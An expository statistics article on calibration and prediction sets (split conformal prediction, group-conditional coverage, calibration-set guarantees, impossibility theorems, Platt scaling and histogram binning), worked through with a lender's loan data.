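# Calibrating predictions in bins and in groups: histogram binning, batch multicalibration and group-conditional coverage

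## Background: calibrated probabilities, prediction sets and coverage

A predictive model turns the recorded features of a case into a forecast, such as the chance that a borrower will default or the number of dollars they will repay in a year. Many models also give a confidence level, which is often wrong. For example, a classifier that assigns 90% probability to its answers may be right 75% of the time. Post-hoc calibration addresses such errors after training, without changing the model. An analyst compares forecasts with outcomes on labelled cases that were not used in training, then adjusts the forecasts or puts a margin of error around them.

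Histogram binning replaces the model's score with the average outcome among cases with similar scores. Batch multicalibration applies many small corrections until the forecasts are calibrated within each of a list of overlapping groups. Conformal prediction keeps the forecast unchanged and adds a set of plausible outcomes. All three methods have distribution-free guarantees, which hold for any data distribution as long as the cases are drawn independently from it. The guarantees don't require the data to be normally distributed or the model to be accurate. Some need only exchangeability, a weaker condition than independent draws from the same distribution, which means that every ordering of the cases is equally likely.

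### The setting, and a lender

Suppose a trained model is fixed, and a calibration set contains n cases that were kept out of training and whose outcomes are known. A new case then arrives from the same source, with its outcome still unknown. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020) use this setup in *Distribution-free binary classification*. They treat the model as given, so the only randomness is in the calibration set and the new case. They remark that practitioners often use the validation set for calibration, which is safe only if nobody has used it to choose the model. In an exercise in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) describe an analyst who keeps whichever of two models has the lower error on the calibration set, and ask why even this small choice voids the usual guarantee.

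Suppose a lender has 5,000 labelled loans in its calibration set. Each loan's record includes the borrower's application, whether the borrower defaulted in the first year, and the dollars repaid that year. Of these loans, 1,000 went to people under 30 and 500 to the self-employed, including 100 to people in both groups. So 900 borrowers are under 30 but not self-employed, 400 are self-employed but not under 30, and 3,600 are neither. The lender's model gives every applicant a probability of default and a predicted repayment.

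The guarantees below depend on new data coming from the same source as the 5,000 loans. If the lender loosens its approval rules or a recession starts, those loans no longer represent the people applying for credit, and none of the guarantees carries over automatically.

### Calibration, confidence intervals and prediction sets

A model is calibrated if each of its predictions matches the average outcome among the cases that receive it. If X denotes the features of a case, Y its outcome and f(X) the prediction, perfect calibration means that E[Y | f(X) = a] = a for every value a that the model predicts. When the outcome is binary, such as default (Y = 1) or no default (Y = 0), one in five of the borrowers given a 20% chance of default will default. When the outcome is numerical, such as the amount repaid, borrowers with a predicted repayment of $3,000 repay $3,000 on average. The idea comes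 from weather forecasting. Gupta and colleagues recount that meteorologists used it to judge stated chances of rain.

A calibrated model may not be useful. If 6% of all borrowers default, a model that predicts 6% for every applicant is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding whom to lend to. A calibrated model can also give the same score to groups with different default rates. Suppose a sixth of the borrowers with a predicted risk of 20% are self-employed and default at a rate of 30%, while the others default at 18%. The average is still 20%, so the model is still calibrated at that score. Exact calibration cannot be achieved on finite data, so practical methods such as histogram binning aim to bring each prediction within a small error ε of the true average.

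A confidence interval for a probability is a range that contains the true probability with a stated level of confidence. The lender might report that the chance of default among borrowers with a given score lies between 18% and 22%. The underlying outcome may also be numerical, as when the lender puts the chance that such a borrower repays less than $1,000 between 5% and 8%. It matters which probability the interval is about. One candidate is the chance of default given everything on the application. Another is the chance given only the model's score, which pools everyone with that score and is a much easier target. (For the first, useful distribution-free intervals are impossible when the features vary continuously.)

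A prediction set is a set of possible outcomes, or labels, that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − α, where α (alpha) is the miss rate that the user allows. The binary outcome has four possible sets: {default}, {no default}, both labels, or neither. For the numerical outcome, the set is usually an interval, such as $2,400 to $3,600. Coverage is the share of cases whose set contains the true label. If α = 0.1, coverage should be at least 90%.

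Gupta and colleagues give an example that shows how confidence intervals for probabilities differ from prediction sets for outcomes. Suppose that every case has a true probability of exactly 0.5. With enough data, a confidence interval for that probability can shrink to a point. More data doesn't shrink a 90% prediction set in the same way, because the outcome itself remains random. The set has to contain both labels for at least 80% of cases, since predicting a single label for the other 20% is wrong half the time and so already produces the 10% of misses allowed.

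### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is the standard distribution-free way to build prediction sets. Its common form, split conformal prediction, dates from 2002 and takes its name from the split between training data and calibration data. It needs a non-conformity score, a number s(x, y) that is large when a candidate label y fits badly with the model's prediction for x. For a numerical outcome the usual choice is the absolute error, |y − f(x)|. The procedure is short:

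1. Compute the score of every calibration case, using its true label.
2. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take as the threshold the score in position k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new case, admit every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 5,000 loans and α = 0.1, (1 − α)(n + 1) is 4,500.9, which rounds up to k = 4,501, so the lender uses the 4,501st smallest error as the threshold. If that error is $640, each new borrower gets an interval of $640 on either side of their predicted repayment. If k exceeds n, the threshold is infinite and the prediction set contains every label. At α = 0.1, this happens with fewer than nine calibration cases.

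The calibration cases must be ones the model was not trained on. A model fits its training data too closely, so its errors there are smaller than its errors on new cases, and a threshold based on them would be too low.

For the binary outcome, a natural score is minus the probability that the model gives to the candidate label. The threshold is then a minimum probability for including a label. If the minimum is 0.3, an applicant with a 10% chance of default gets the set {no default}, one at 40% gets both labels, and one at 75% gets {default}. When a model is right in well over 90% of cases, the minimum can rise above 0.5, and then some applicants whose chance of default is near 50% get no label. An empty set always misses the true label, and it appears because the user allowed a miss rate of 10% and the model would otherwise miss less often.

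Any score function gives valid coverage, but the choice determines what the sets look like. The absolute error gives every case an interval of the same width. Angelopoulos and colleagues, who call the choice of score function the most important decision in applying the method, list alternatives whose widths vary by case. One divides the error by an estimate of how noisy outcomes are for similar cases, so that intervals are wider where the noise is larger. Another starts with the interval between estimates of a low and a high quantile of the outcome, then moves both ends outward or inward by the same calibrated amount.

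### Why the coverage is right

The proof uses only the ranks of the scores. We add the new case's score, computed with its true label, to the n calibration scores and assume for now that no two scores are equal. All n + 1 cases come from the same source and are scored by the same fixed function, so every ordering of the scores is equally likely, and the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. The new score is at or below the k-th smallest calibration score exactly when it is one of the k smallest of all n + 1 scores, which has probability k/(n + 1).

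Since k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up, and rounding up adds less than 1, the result is

1 − α ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

For the lender, coverage is 4,501/5,001, or 90.002%. The formula uses n + 1 rather than n because the new case is ranked along with the n calibration cases. This matters a good deal in small samples. With ten calibration cases, the ninth smallest score covers 90% of the calibration set but only 9/11, or 82%, of new cases. The formula gives the tenth smallest score instead, which covers 10/11, or 91%, of new cases.

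The lower bound holds even when scores tie, but the upper bound requires continuous scores, or at least scores without ties. For example, if a score function returns the same number for every case and label, the threshold equals that number, every set contains every label, and coverage is 100%. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a more general upper bound, which adds the probability that the new score ties with a calibration score. Dollar errors from a model with finely graded predictions rarely tie, but a default model with only a handful of possible outputs produces many ties, and its sets may then be larger than necessary.

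This argument does not depend on the quality of the model. A bad model has large errors, so the threshold is high and the intervals are wide, but coverage is still 90%. Coverage of 90% is therefore no evidence that the model is accurate. The width of the intervals does reflect the model's accuracy.

### Overall coverage and coverage within groups

The rank argument concerns marginal coverage, the share of all cases whose true label falls in the prediction set. A bank regulator or a self-employed applicant may care about coverage within a particular group. Group-conditional coverage is the same share computed within each of a list of groups named in advance. For each group G, the requirement is P(Y ∈ C(X) | X ∈ G) ≥ 1 − α, where C(X) is the prediction set.

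Marginal coverage is a weighted average of the coverage in the groups that make up the population, and an average of 90% leaves a lot of room. The self-employed are a tenth of the lender's borrowers. Suppose that their incomes jump about, the model's errors are larger for them, and their intervals contain the true repayment only 80% of the time. Coverage among everyone else is then 91.1%, because

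0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 91.1% = 90%.

In 5,000 future loans, that means 400 hits among 500 self-employed borrowers and 4,100 among the other 4,500. The procedure is working as intended, but the larger group mostly determines its single threshold.

Coverage in a group that makes up a share w of the population can be as low as 1 − α/w, if everyone outside the group has 100% coverage. This floor is 50% for borrowers under 30, who are a fifth of the total, and zero for the self-employed. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) derives a bound of the same form for individual feature values. With 90% marginal coverage, at least 80% of cases have features at which coverage is 50% or more. A crude remedy is for the lender to require 99% coverage overall, which guarantees at least 90% in any group that makes up a tenth of borrowers but widens everybody's intervals.

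Less extreme gaps appear in real data. In *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, Rafe and Das (2026) used a Pew Research Center panel of 4,591 US adults to predict, on a five-point scale, what effect people expected AI to have. They set a coverage target of 90% and repeated the analysis over 100 random splits of the data. Their strongest model had 90.5% coverage overall, but its average coverage in 12 groups defined by race and education ranged from 86.7% for Black college graduates to 92.3% for respondents in the "Asian / Other" category with some college education.

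Within a single split, coverage in the best-covered and worst-covered groups differed by 13.5 points on average. That gap probably overstates the problem, because the smallest group has only about 30 test respondents per split, and a coverage rate measured on 30 people has a standard deviation of about 5 points from chance alone. The averages over 100 splits are more reliable, and in those one group is still more than 3 points below the target.

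Such a shortfall matters more in some groups than in others. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) gives the example of a model that predicts how strongly candidate drugs bind to their target. Its prediction sets can reach 90% coverage over all compounds and still understate the uncertainty for the most promising ones, which a laboratory will spend money on.

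### Average guarantees and calibration-set guarantees

Marginal coverage averages over calibration sets as well as groups. Colombo explains that the probability in the conformal guarantee is over the features of the new case, its label, and the draw of the calibration set. In practice, a user calibrates a model once and then applies it to many new cases, so the coverage they get depends on the one calibration set they drew.

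If a thousand lenders use the same model and each computes a threshold from its own 5,000 loans, drawn from the same population, the thresholds will differ because the samples do. One lender might get 89.5% coverage on its future loans and another 90.6%. Under an average guarantee, the mean coverage over all these lenders is at least 90%. Under a calibration-set guarantee, at least a share 1 − δ of the lenders each reach a stated level, where delta (δ) is the chance of an unlucky calibration set. Papers also call the second kind PAC (for "probably approximately correct"), training-conditional or sample-conditional.

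A guarantee that holds only on average over calibration sets can be nearly worthless to someone who has just one. Angelopoulos and colleagues show this for full conformal prediction, an older variant that needs no separate calibration set but takes more computation, because it refits the model for every candidate label. They construct a score function that gives 100% coverage on about nine data sets in ten and 0% on the rest, so the average is 90%, as the theorem requires. They designed the score to fail this way, and ordinary scores may behave well, but the average guarantee does not rule out such failures.

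Split conformal prediction cannot fail in this way when the cases are independent draws, because the spread of its coverage has a known form. For example, with nine calibration cases and α = 0.1, the threshold is the largest of the nine scores. True coverage falls below 80% only if all nine scores come from the lowest 80% of the score distribution, which has a probability of 0.8 to the ninth power, or 13%. The same reasoning for any number n of calibration cases shows that coverage follows a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1. When (1 − α)(n + 1) is a whole number, its mean is 1 − α and its variance is α(1 − α)/(n + 2). *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) connects this result with the tolerance intervals that the statistician Samuel Wilks worked out in the 1940s. With tied scores, coverage can only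 be higher than the Beta distribution indicates.

Duchi (2025), in *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, credits a simpler bound to Vladimir Vovk and proves it in a few lines. The probability that coverage falls more than γ below 1 − α is at most exp(−2nγ²). Coverage can fall this far only if the threshold is too low, which requires at least a share 1 − α of the calibration scores to lie below a level that at most a share 1 − α − γ of the population's scores lie below. The bound then follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average can differ from its expected value.

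The table compares the two for α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, assuming continuous scores. The sizes match the lender's data: 100 loans to self-employed people under 30, 500 to the self-employed, 1,000 to people under 30, and 5,000 in all.

| Calibration cases | Standard deviation of coverage | Level that 95% of calibration sets reach (Beta distribution) | Same level by the simpler bound |
|---|---|---|---|
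| 100 | 3.0 points | 84.8% | 77.8% |
| 500 | 1.3 points | 87.7% | 84.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | 88.4% | 86.1% |
| 5,000 | 0.4 points | 89.3% | 88.3% |

The average guarantee is 90% in every row, so the extra data improves only the reliability of the coverage. The simpler bound is safe, but it requires about 15,000 calibration cases for 95% confidence of at least 89% coverage, while the Beta distribution shows that roughly 2,500 are enough. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026), which concerns the states a physical system can reach, uses the Beta distribution to find the size of calibration set needed for a given level of confidence.

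A lender that wants at least 90% coverage with 95% confidence can also get it from its existing data by raising the threshold slightly. With 5,000 loans, it would use roughly the 4,535th smallest error instead of the 4,501st. This widens the intervals slightly and requires a stronger assumption. Exchangeable cases are enough for the average guarantee, but the calibration-set guarantee needs independent draws, because only then does the distribution of the calibration scores approach the true distribution as n grows.

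## Choosing a guarantee that can be had without assumptions about the data

Intervals with 90% marginal coverage can have only 80% coverage among the self-employed, so a self-employed applicant may want an interval that is right 90% of the time for people with exactly their application. The lender may want the true chance of default given everything on the form. Without assumptions about the data, no method can provide either one in a useful form. The proofs show which weaker guarantees remain possible.

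### Coverage at every feature value

The stronger requirement is that P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for every distribution of the data and almost every feature value x, where "almost every" allows exceptions with a total probability of zero. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, adapted a lemma by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman to show what this implies when the features vary continuously, so that no single value has positive probability. For a numerical outcome, the prediction set at almost every x is infinitely long with probability at least 1 − α. For a binary outcome, the set at almost every x includes each label with probability at least 1 − α. A 90% set for default would then include "default" and "no default" each at least 90% of the time for almost every applicant.

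The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that applicants in some region of feature values get intervals shorter than $10,000 with a probability of 15%, which is more than the allowed 10% miss rate. We can shrink the region until the 5,000 calibration loans almost certainly include nobody from it. A second population could be identical outside the region but have repayments inside it that are spread over many millions of dollars. A sample of 5,000 loans would almost certainly look the same in both populations, so the method would still give short intervals in the region about 15% of the time, and nearly all of them would miss. Coverage in the region would then be below 90%, which breaks the guarantee. The same argument works for any finite length.

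A lender that knows repayments lie between $0 and $5,000 can rule out the second population, but its prediction set must still have an average length of at least $4,500. If the method left some repayment out of the set more than 10% of the time, we could give everyone in the small region that repayment, and coverage there would fall below 90%. Each possible repayment must therefore be in the set at least 90% of the time, which makes the average length at least 90% of $5,000.

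Vovk notes that a method can meet the requirement without using the data, by returning the set of all possible outcomes with probability 1 − α and the empty set otherwise. A method that uses the data can do little better when features vary continuously, but it can improve on this at a feature value that has positive probability. For example, if the lender recorded only whether a borrower was under 30 and whether they were self-employed, it could compute a separate threshold for each of the four combinations, and the smallest group would still have 100 loans. Assumptions about the data also help. Vovk cites a method that achieves useful coverage at every feature value if the data follow a linear model with normal errors.

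### Coverage in every large group

A natural compromise is to require coverage in every group above a certain size, rather than at every single feature value. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) examined the requirement that coverage be at least 1 − α in every group that makes up a share w or more of the population, without naming the groups in advance. Raising overall coverage to 1 − αw is a crude way to meet this requirement. For α = 0.1 and groups of at least a tenth of the population, overall coverage would have to be 99%.

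They proved that no method can do substantially better. If L(p) is the shortest average length at which someone who knew the whole distribution could reach marginal coverage p, then any method with the guarantee has an average length of at least

min over c between 0 and 1 of (1 − α)/(1 − cα) × L(1 − cαw).

Setting c = 1 gives the crude remedy. Smaller values of c give methods that aim for even higher coverage and occasionally return an empty set at random.

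Suppose the lender's errors are normal with the same spread for everyone. Ordinary 90% intervals would then already have 90% coverage in every group. But a method that guarantees this coverage for all distributions must also work when the errors don't follow this pattern. By the formula, its intervals must be at least 57% wider, so $640 on either side of the prediction becomes about $1,000.

The guarantee is hard to meet because it covers groups that nobody would think of naming. With continuous features, no amount of data can rule out that the application fully determines the repayment in a way too intricate to detect. In that case, the borrowers whose intervals miss are a group defined by features. If they are 5% of all borrowers, then together with another 5% whose intervals are right, they form a group that is a tenth of the population and has 50% coverage. To keep coverage at 90% in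 every group of that size, the method can miss at most 1% of borrowers overall.

Useful guarantees are possible again when the list of groups is limited. Barber and colleagues measure the richness of a list by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that its groups can split in every possible way. If the VC dimension is at least 2n + 2, a version of the lower bound above for exchangeable data still applies. If it is far below wn/(log n)², a variant of split conformal prediction comes close to the best intervals of its type. This variant gives each case the largest threshold of any group it belongs to. For the lender's 5,000 loans and groups of a tenth, wn/(log n)² is about 7. Eight named groups have a VC dimension of at most 3. The set of all round neighbourhoods in a space of 20 features has a VC dimension of 21, which is too large for the theorem to help.

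### Calibrated probabilities: three linked theorems

The same obstacle applies to probabilities. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, considered confidence intervals for the chance of a binary outcome given all the features of a case. If the features vary continuously, any distribution-free interval that contains this chance with probability 1 − δ must also contain the outcome itself, 0 or 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, which makes the interval wide. If every borrower had a 6% chance of default, a 90% interval would average at least 30 percentage points in width and a 95% interval at least 58, no matter how many loans the lender had.

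Three theorems by Gupta and colleagues together show that if the model's score varies continuously, no method can guarantee a good estimate of even the easier target, the chance of default given only that score, without assumptions about the data.

Their first theorem links calibration to confidence intervals. A predictor f is calibrated within ε if |E[Y | f(X)] − f(X)| ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Rearranging this definition shows that the interval from f(X) − ε to f(X) + ε contains the true average outcome at that score with the same probability. For example, if a prediction of 20% is within 2 points of the true average outcome, that average lies between 18% and 22%.

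Conversely, given a confidence interval for each score, we can predict the interval's midpoint, and the predictions are calibrated within half the width of the widest interval. This holds even when several scores share a midpoint. For example, if two scores have intervals of 10–20% and 12–18%, we predict 15% for both. If each interval contains the true average for its score, both averages are within 5 points of 15%. The true average among all cases predicted at 15% is a weighted average of the two, so it is also within 5 points.

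By the second theorem, a distribution-free interval for the average outcome at each score must also work as a prediction set, provided that no single score has positive probability. If we draw a list of ten billion borrowers from the real population and treat the list as a population of its own, no two borrowers on it share a score, so the average outcome at each score is one borrower's own outcome. The interval must work for this population too, so it contains the borrower's outcome with probability at least 1 − δ.

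We draw 5,000 calibration cases and one new case at random from the list. These 5,001 draws differ from 5,001 draws from the real population only if the same borrower comes up twice, which has a chance of about 0.1%. The interval must therefore contain the outcome almost as often in the real population as it does on the list, and the gap shrinks to zero as the list gets longer.

A lower bound on the width follows. Suppose the outcome is a fair coin toss at every score. The interval contains the true average, 0.5, and the outcome, 0 or 1, each with probability at least 1 − δ. It therefore contains both with probability at least 1 − 2δ, and when it does, it is at least 0.5 wide. Its expected width is thus at least 0.5 × (1 − 2δ) = 0.5 − δ, or 40 percentage points at δ = 0.1. More data doesn't lower this bound, even though an interval of zero width would be correct here. For methods that use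 only scores and outcomes, applying Barber's bound with the score as the single feature raises the minimum to 90 points.

The same obstacle arises for outcomes that aren't binary. Medarametla and Candès (2021), in *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference*, proved that a distribution-free interval for the median outcome given the features must also contain the outcome itself at least as often as its stated confidence level. The problem is worse for the mean of an unbounded outcome, since a 1956 result rules out useful distribution-free intervals even for the overall mean.

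### Platt scaling and temperature scaling

The third theorem concerns two popular ways of correcting a classifier. Platt scaling passes the model's score through an S-shaped curve whose slope and position are fitted on the calibration set. Temperature scaling, common for neural networks, divides the log-odds of the prediction by a single fitted number. Both corrections are one-to-one, meaning that cases with different scores still have different scores after the correction.

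Gupta and colleagues proved that no one-to-one correction can be distribution-free calibrated, even with unlimited data. Such a correction changes the score values without merging different scores, so the average outcome given the corrected score is the same as given the original. If the corrected score were always calibrated within ε, it would provide a distribution-free interval of width 2ε for that average. By the second theorem, 2ε must be at least 0.5 − δ for some distribution. At δ = 0.1, no one-to-one correction can guarantee a calibration error below 20 percentage points.

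This result concerns the worst case, and scaling may work very well on a given data set. If the default rate follows an S-shaped curve in the score, 5,000 loans are plenty for Platt scaling, which estimates only two numbers. Even if the curve is only roughly right, the errors may be too small to matter. The theorem relies on distributions where the default rate could jump up and down between neighbouring scores, more finely than any sample reveals, and few lenders would expect that. But to expect the default rate to change smoothly with the score is to make an assumption about the data, and anyone who relies on scaling has to defend it.

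A coarser failure is more plausible. Suppose the default rate is 10% at scores near 0.2, 30% near 0.3 and 10% again near 0.4, perhaps because the model misjudges one type of loan. Platt scaling and temperature scaling can't fix this because they always map higher scores to higher probabilities, but comparing average outcomes across ranges of the score would reveal it.

The theorem also covers only one-to-one corrections, so it excludes isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function and gives many scores the same value. Gupta and colleagues conjecture that the theorem extends to every parametric method with continuous output. They advise adding some form of binning as the last step. For example, a user can keep Platt scaling for its smooth fit and then bin its output.

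Computers store scores to a limited number of digits, so the number of possible scores is finite, but it can still be too large for distribution-free intervals to become narrow. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) shows that if the features take M distinct values, the width of such an interval can shrink towards zero only if M is well below n², where n is the number of observations. As in the birthday problem, repeats among n draws from M equally likely values are rare until n² is comparable to M, and without repeats the data contain only one outcome per value. For 5,000 loans, n² is 25 million. A standard 32-bit number between 0 and 1 has about a billion possible values, which is far too many, while a score rounded to whole percentages has 101.

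### Bins and groups

These results all arise because, when every case has its own feature value or score, the data contain only one outcome for each value, which gives almost no information about the average. The remedy is to pool cases. Gupta and colleagues show that any perfectly calibrated predictor amounts to dividing the cases into parts and predicting the average outcome in each. The coarsest division has a single part, so everyone gets the overall default rate of 6%. The finest division makes every feature value its own part, so the predictor is the true chance of default given the whole application. Distribution-free calibration is possible only towards the coarse end.

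Histogram binning pools cases with similar scores, and the error in each bin shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of cases in it. Batch multicalibration pools cases by both predicted value and membership in named groups. With either method, the guarantee applies to the average over each pool, and people in the same pool may still have different risks.

Prediction sets with marginal coverage don't need this kind of pooling, because marginal coverage is a single average over the whole population and every calibration case counts toward it as a hit or a miss. The score function can be as finely graded as the user likes. Pooling is needed only when the user wants coverage within parts of the population.

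### Targets between the average and every feature value

Recent work looks for guarantees that are stronger than marginal coverage but don't depend on a short list of groups. Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, treat the miss rate as a function of the feature value, α(x), and limit its size as measured by an L^k norm:

(E[α(X)^k])^(1/k) ≤ α.

When k = 1, the condition is marginal coverage. As k grows, large miss rates weigh more heavily, and in the limit the condition requires coverage at every feature value. For any level t, the share of cases with a miss rate of t or more is at most (α/t)^k. With α = 0.1, at most half the cases can have a miss rate of 20% or more when k = 1, at most a quarter when k = 2, and at most an eighth when k = 3.

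For k = 2, the miss rate in any group that makes up a tenth of the population can be at most 32%, whereas marginal coverage alone allows 100%. This is an improvement, but it can leave moderate gaps between groups almost unchanged. In the lender's example, the self-employed had a miss rate of 20% and everyone else 8.9%. If the miss rate varied only with employment status, its L² norm would be 10.5%. The lender could bring the norm down to 10% by cutting both miss rates by a twentieth, which would still leave the self-employed with a miss rate of 19%.

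Even this guarantee is hard to achieve for single feature values once k is 2 or more. With one outcome per feature value, the data can be used to estimate the average miss rate but not how much it varies. Lee and Ren therefore replace α(x) with a weighted average of the miss rate in the neighbourhood of x. For k = 2, their method pairs up the calibration cases, picks a random centre for each pair, and gives more weight to cases near the centre. Two independent cases that each miss with probability p both miss with probability p², so the weighted frequency of double misses estimates the square of the local miss rate. The method then uses the smallest threshold at which the weighted average of these double misses, plus a small correction, is at most α².

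The method gives an exact finite-sample guarantee for neighbourhoods, whose width the user must choose, as with a bin. It also uses one threshold for everyone, so it protects difficult cases by widening all the sets. Lee and Ren illustrate this with simulations that use a single feature between 0 and 10, noise five times as large above 8 as below it, and a target miss rate of 20%. With the absolute error as the score, split conformal prediction missed too often for a subset of cases, probably those above 8. The new method reduced miss rates across most of the range but produced wider sets. With a score based on estimated quantiles, which already adapts to the noise, the two methods gave similar sets, so in this example a better score function removed most of the need for a stronger guarantee.

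Colombo takes a related approach that uses the variance of coverage across feature values. With a target of 95% and a variance of 0.01, at least 90% of cases have feature values at which coverage is 65% or more. Marginal coverage alone guarantees only 50% for the same share of cases. Colombo's estimates of the variance on four data sets lie between 0.007 and 0.015, but they are unreliable because each local coverage rate is an average over only about log n neighbours, which is five for a few hundred cases. Even if coverage were 95% everywhere, averaging five hits or misses would produce a variance of about 0.0095 by chance. Turning such an estimate into a guarantee also requires a known limit on its error. Coverage at a feature value is the probability of a binary event, so by Barber's result no tight limit can be established without assumptions.

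*Conditional Predictive Inference for General Structured Data with Group Symmetries* (2026) surveys other compromises, including coverage in the neighbourhood of a case and coverage under a chosen class of reweightings of the population. Each either averages over more than a single feature value or adds an assumption.

### What the user has to decide

Whether to use a probability or a prediction set depends on the decision it will inform. If 6% of borrowers default, the set {no default} for every applicant has 94% coverage, so a 90% prediction set for default can be valid but useless. To set an interest rate, the lender needs a calibrated probability of default. An interval for the amount repaid, however, can help the lender plan how much cash to hold.

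A lender that wants more than an overall average must also choose its bins or groups, preferably before looking at the calibration outcomes. Every further division leaves fewer cases in each part. Ten equally filled bins of the score hold 500 loans each, but splitting the 100 self-employed borrowers under 30 into ten bins would leave about ten in each, too few to reliably distinguish a default rate of 5% from one of 20%. Vovk suggests having at least about 100 cases in a typical category. If each borrower belongs to exactly one group, the lender can calibrate each group separately. But a self-employed borrower under 30 belongs to two of the lender's groups, so the prediction for that borrower has to work for both.

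Finally, the user has to decide whether an average guarantee is enough. It describes the long-run results of a firm that recalibrates every month on fresh data fairly well, because those results average over many calibration sets. A lender that calibrates once and uses the result for three years relies on a single calibration set, so it is better served by a calibration-set guarantee. The difference between the two guarantees is largest in small groups, such as the lender's 100 self-employed borrowers under 30.

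## Calibrating probabilities in bins

Bianca Zadrozny and Charles Elkan introduced histogram binning in 2001 to correct a naive Bayes classifier, a simple model whose probabilities tend to be too extreme. Unlike Platt scaling and temperature scaling, histogram binning has a distribution-free guarantee.

### The procedure

Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, analysed a version with five steps:

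1. Compute the model's score for each of the n calibration cases.
2. Sort the cases by score.
3. Cut the sorted list into B bins of equal size, using B − 1 of the cases as the edges between bins.
4. In each bin, average the labels of the cases that lie strictly between the edges.
5. For a new case, find the bin that contains its score and predict that bin's average.

With 5,000 loans and ten bins, the scores of nine loans set the edges between bins, and each bin has at least 499 other loans. Suppose one bin covers scores from 11% to 14%, and 45 of its 499 borrowers defaulted. Every new applicant with a score in that range then gets a predicted default risk of 9.0%.

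The predictions don't have to rise with the score, so the bins can show a real fall in the default rate from one range of scores to the next. But chance also produces such reversals. If the true default rates in two neighbouring bins are 6% and 7%, with 499 loans in each, the observed rates will be in the wrong order in about a quarter of calibration sets.

### Where to put the edges

The simplest choice is bins of equal width, such as 0–10%, 10–20% and so on. Their edges can be set without data, but some bins can end up almost empty. If 4,200 of the lender's loans have scores below 10% and only eight have scores above 70%, the top three bins share eight loans, and their averages are very unreliable. Bins of equal count avoid this problem because each average uses about the same number of labels.

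The edges of equal-count bins have to come from data. A cautious analyst splits the calibration set in two, using one part to place the edges and the other to compute the averages. Gupta and colleagues proved a guarantee for this version in 2020, but it leaves the labels in the first part unused. Zadrozny and Elkan's original method uses every case for both purposes, and so does the five-step version above, except for the B − 1 cases that set the edges.

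In 2019, Ananya Kumar, Percy Liang and Tengyu Ma proposed a hybrid called scaling-binning. It fits a smooth curve such as Platt scaling, bins the curve's output, and predicts the average fitted probability in each bin instead of the average outcome. As Gupta and Ramdas explain, the number of cases it needs grows only with the logarithm of B, because it doesn't have to estimate each bin separately. However, it only guarantees that the error of the binned predictions is at most about √2 times the curve's error plus ε, and without assumptions about the data the curve's error can be large.

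An analyst can also fit a curve first and then average outcomes in bins. Fitting the curve first changes the final predictions only if the bins have equal width. A rising curve keeps the borrowers in the same order, so equal-count bins contain the same borrowers as before.

### A bound for fixed bins

If the bins don't depend on the calibration cases, the labels in a bin are independent draws and standard inequalities apply. Gupta and colleagues use an empirical Bernstein bound, which takes account of how much the labels in a bin vary. With probability at least 1 − δ, the observed average in every bin is within

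√(2V log(3B/δ) / N) + 3 log(3B/δ) / N

of the true average, where N is the number of calibration cases in the bin and V is the variance of their labels. (Logarithms are natural throughout.) For a default rate p, V is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and close to zero when outcomes are nearly certain.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler bound, √(log(2B/δ) / (2N)), which ignores the variance. The table compares the two bounds for ten bins and δ = 0.1.

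| Default rate in the bin | Error bound with 500 loans in the bin | Error bound with 5,000 loans in the bin |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (Bernstein) | 4.9 points | 0.8 points |
| 6% (Bernstein) | 7.0 points | 1.5 points |
| 50% (Bernstein) | 11.0 points | 2.7 points |
| Any rate (Hoeffding) | 7.3 points | 2.3 points |

The Bernstein bound is better for rare outcomes, but at 500 loans its second term alone adds 3.4 points. That term shrinks as 1/N, faster than 1/√N, so the advantage becomes large only when the bins contain many loans.

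### Why the same cases can serve twice

Gupta and Ramdas proved that the cases in a bin behave like a random sample of the borrowers who will later fall into it, even when the bin edges come from the calibration cases themselves.

The simplest example has two bins and an odd number of cases, n = 2m + 1, with the edge at the median score M. Once we know M, the m cases below it behave like m independent draws from the population of cases with scores below M, because M gives no information about their scores except that they lie below it. The procedure leaves the median case out of both averages because its score is exactly M.

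In general, if each score has density f, the joint density of n independent scores is the product of their values of f. If we fix two neighbouring edges at a and b, the joint density of the scores between them is proportional to the same product taken over those scores, with each restricted to the range from a to b. These scores are therefore distributed as independent draws from f restricted to that range. Knowing the other edges does not change this distribution, because once a and b are fixed, the scores between them are independent of everything outside.

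So the labels in each bin are independent draws with the same average as future cases in that bin. For a bin with m labels, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of an error above ε to 2exp(−2mε²). Each bin has at least ⌊n/B⌋ − 1 labels, where the brackets mean rounding down. We add up the failure probabilities of all B bins, set the total equal to δ, and solve for ε:

ε = √( log(2B/δ) / (2(⌊n/B⌋ − 1)) ).

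For the lender, n = 5,000, B = 10 and δ = 0.1, so ε = √(5.30/998), or about 0.073. With probability at least 90% over the draw of the 5,000 loans, all ten predictions are within 7.3 percentage points of their bins' true default rates. This is a calibration-set guarantee of per-bin calibration. It still holds if two bins have the same average, because the true rate for the two together lies between their separate true rates. The bound is larger by 1/⌊n/B⌋, or 0.2 points here, for Zadrozny and Elkan's original version, which includes edge cases in the averages.

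The argument depends on choosing the bin edges without looking at the labels. A lender that moved an edge to collect a run of defaults in one bin would overestimate the default rate of future borrowers in that bin.

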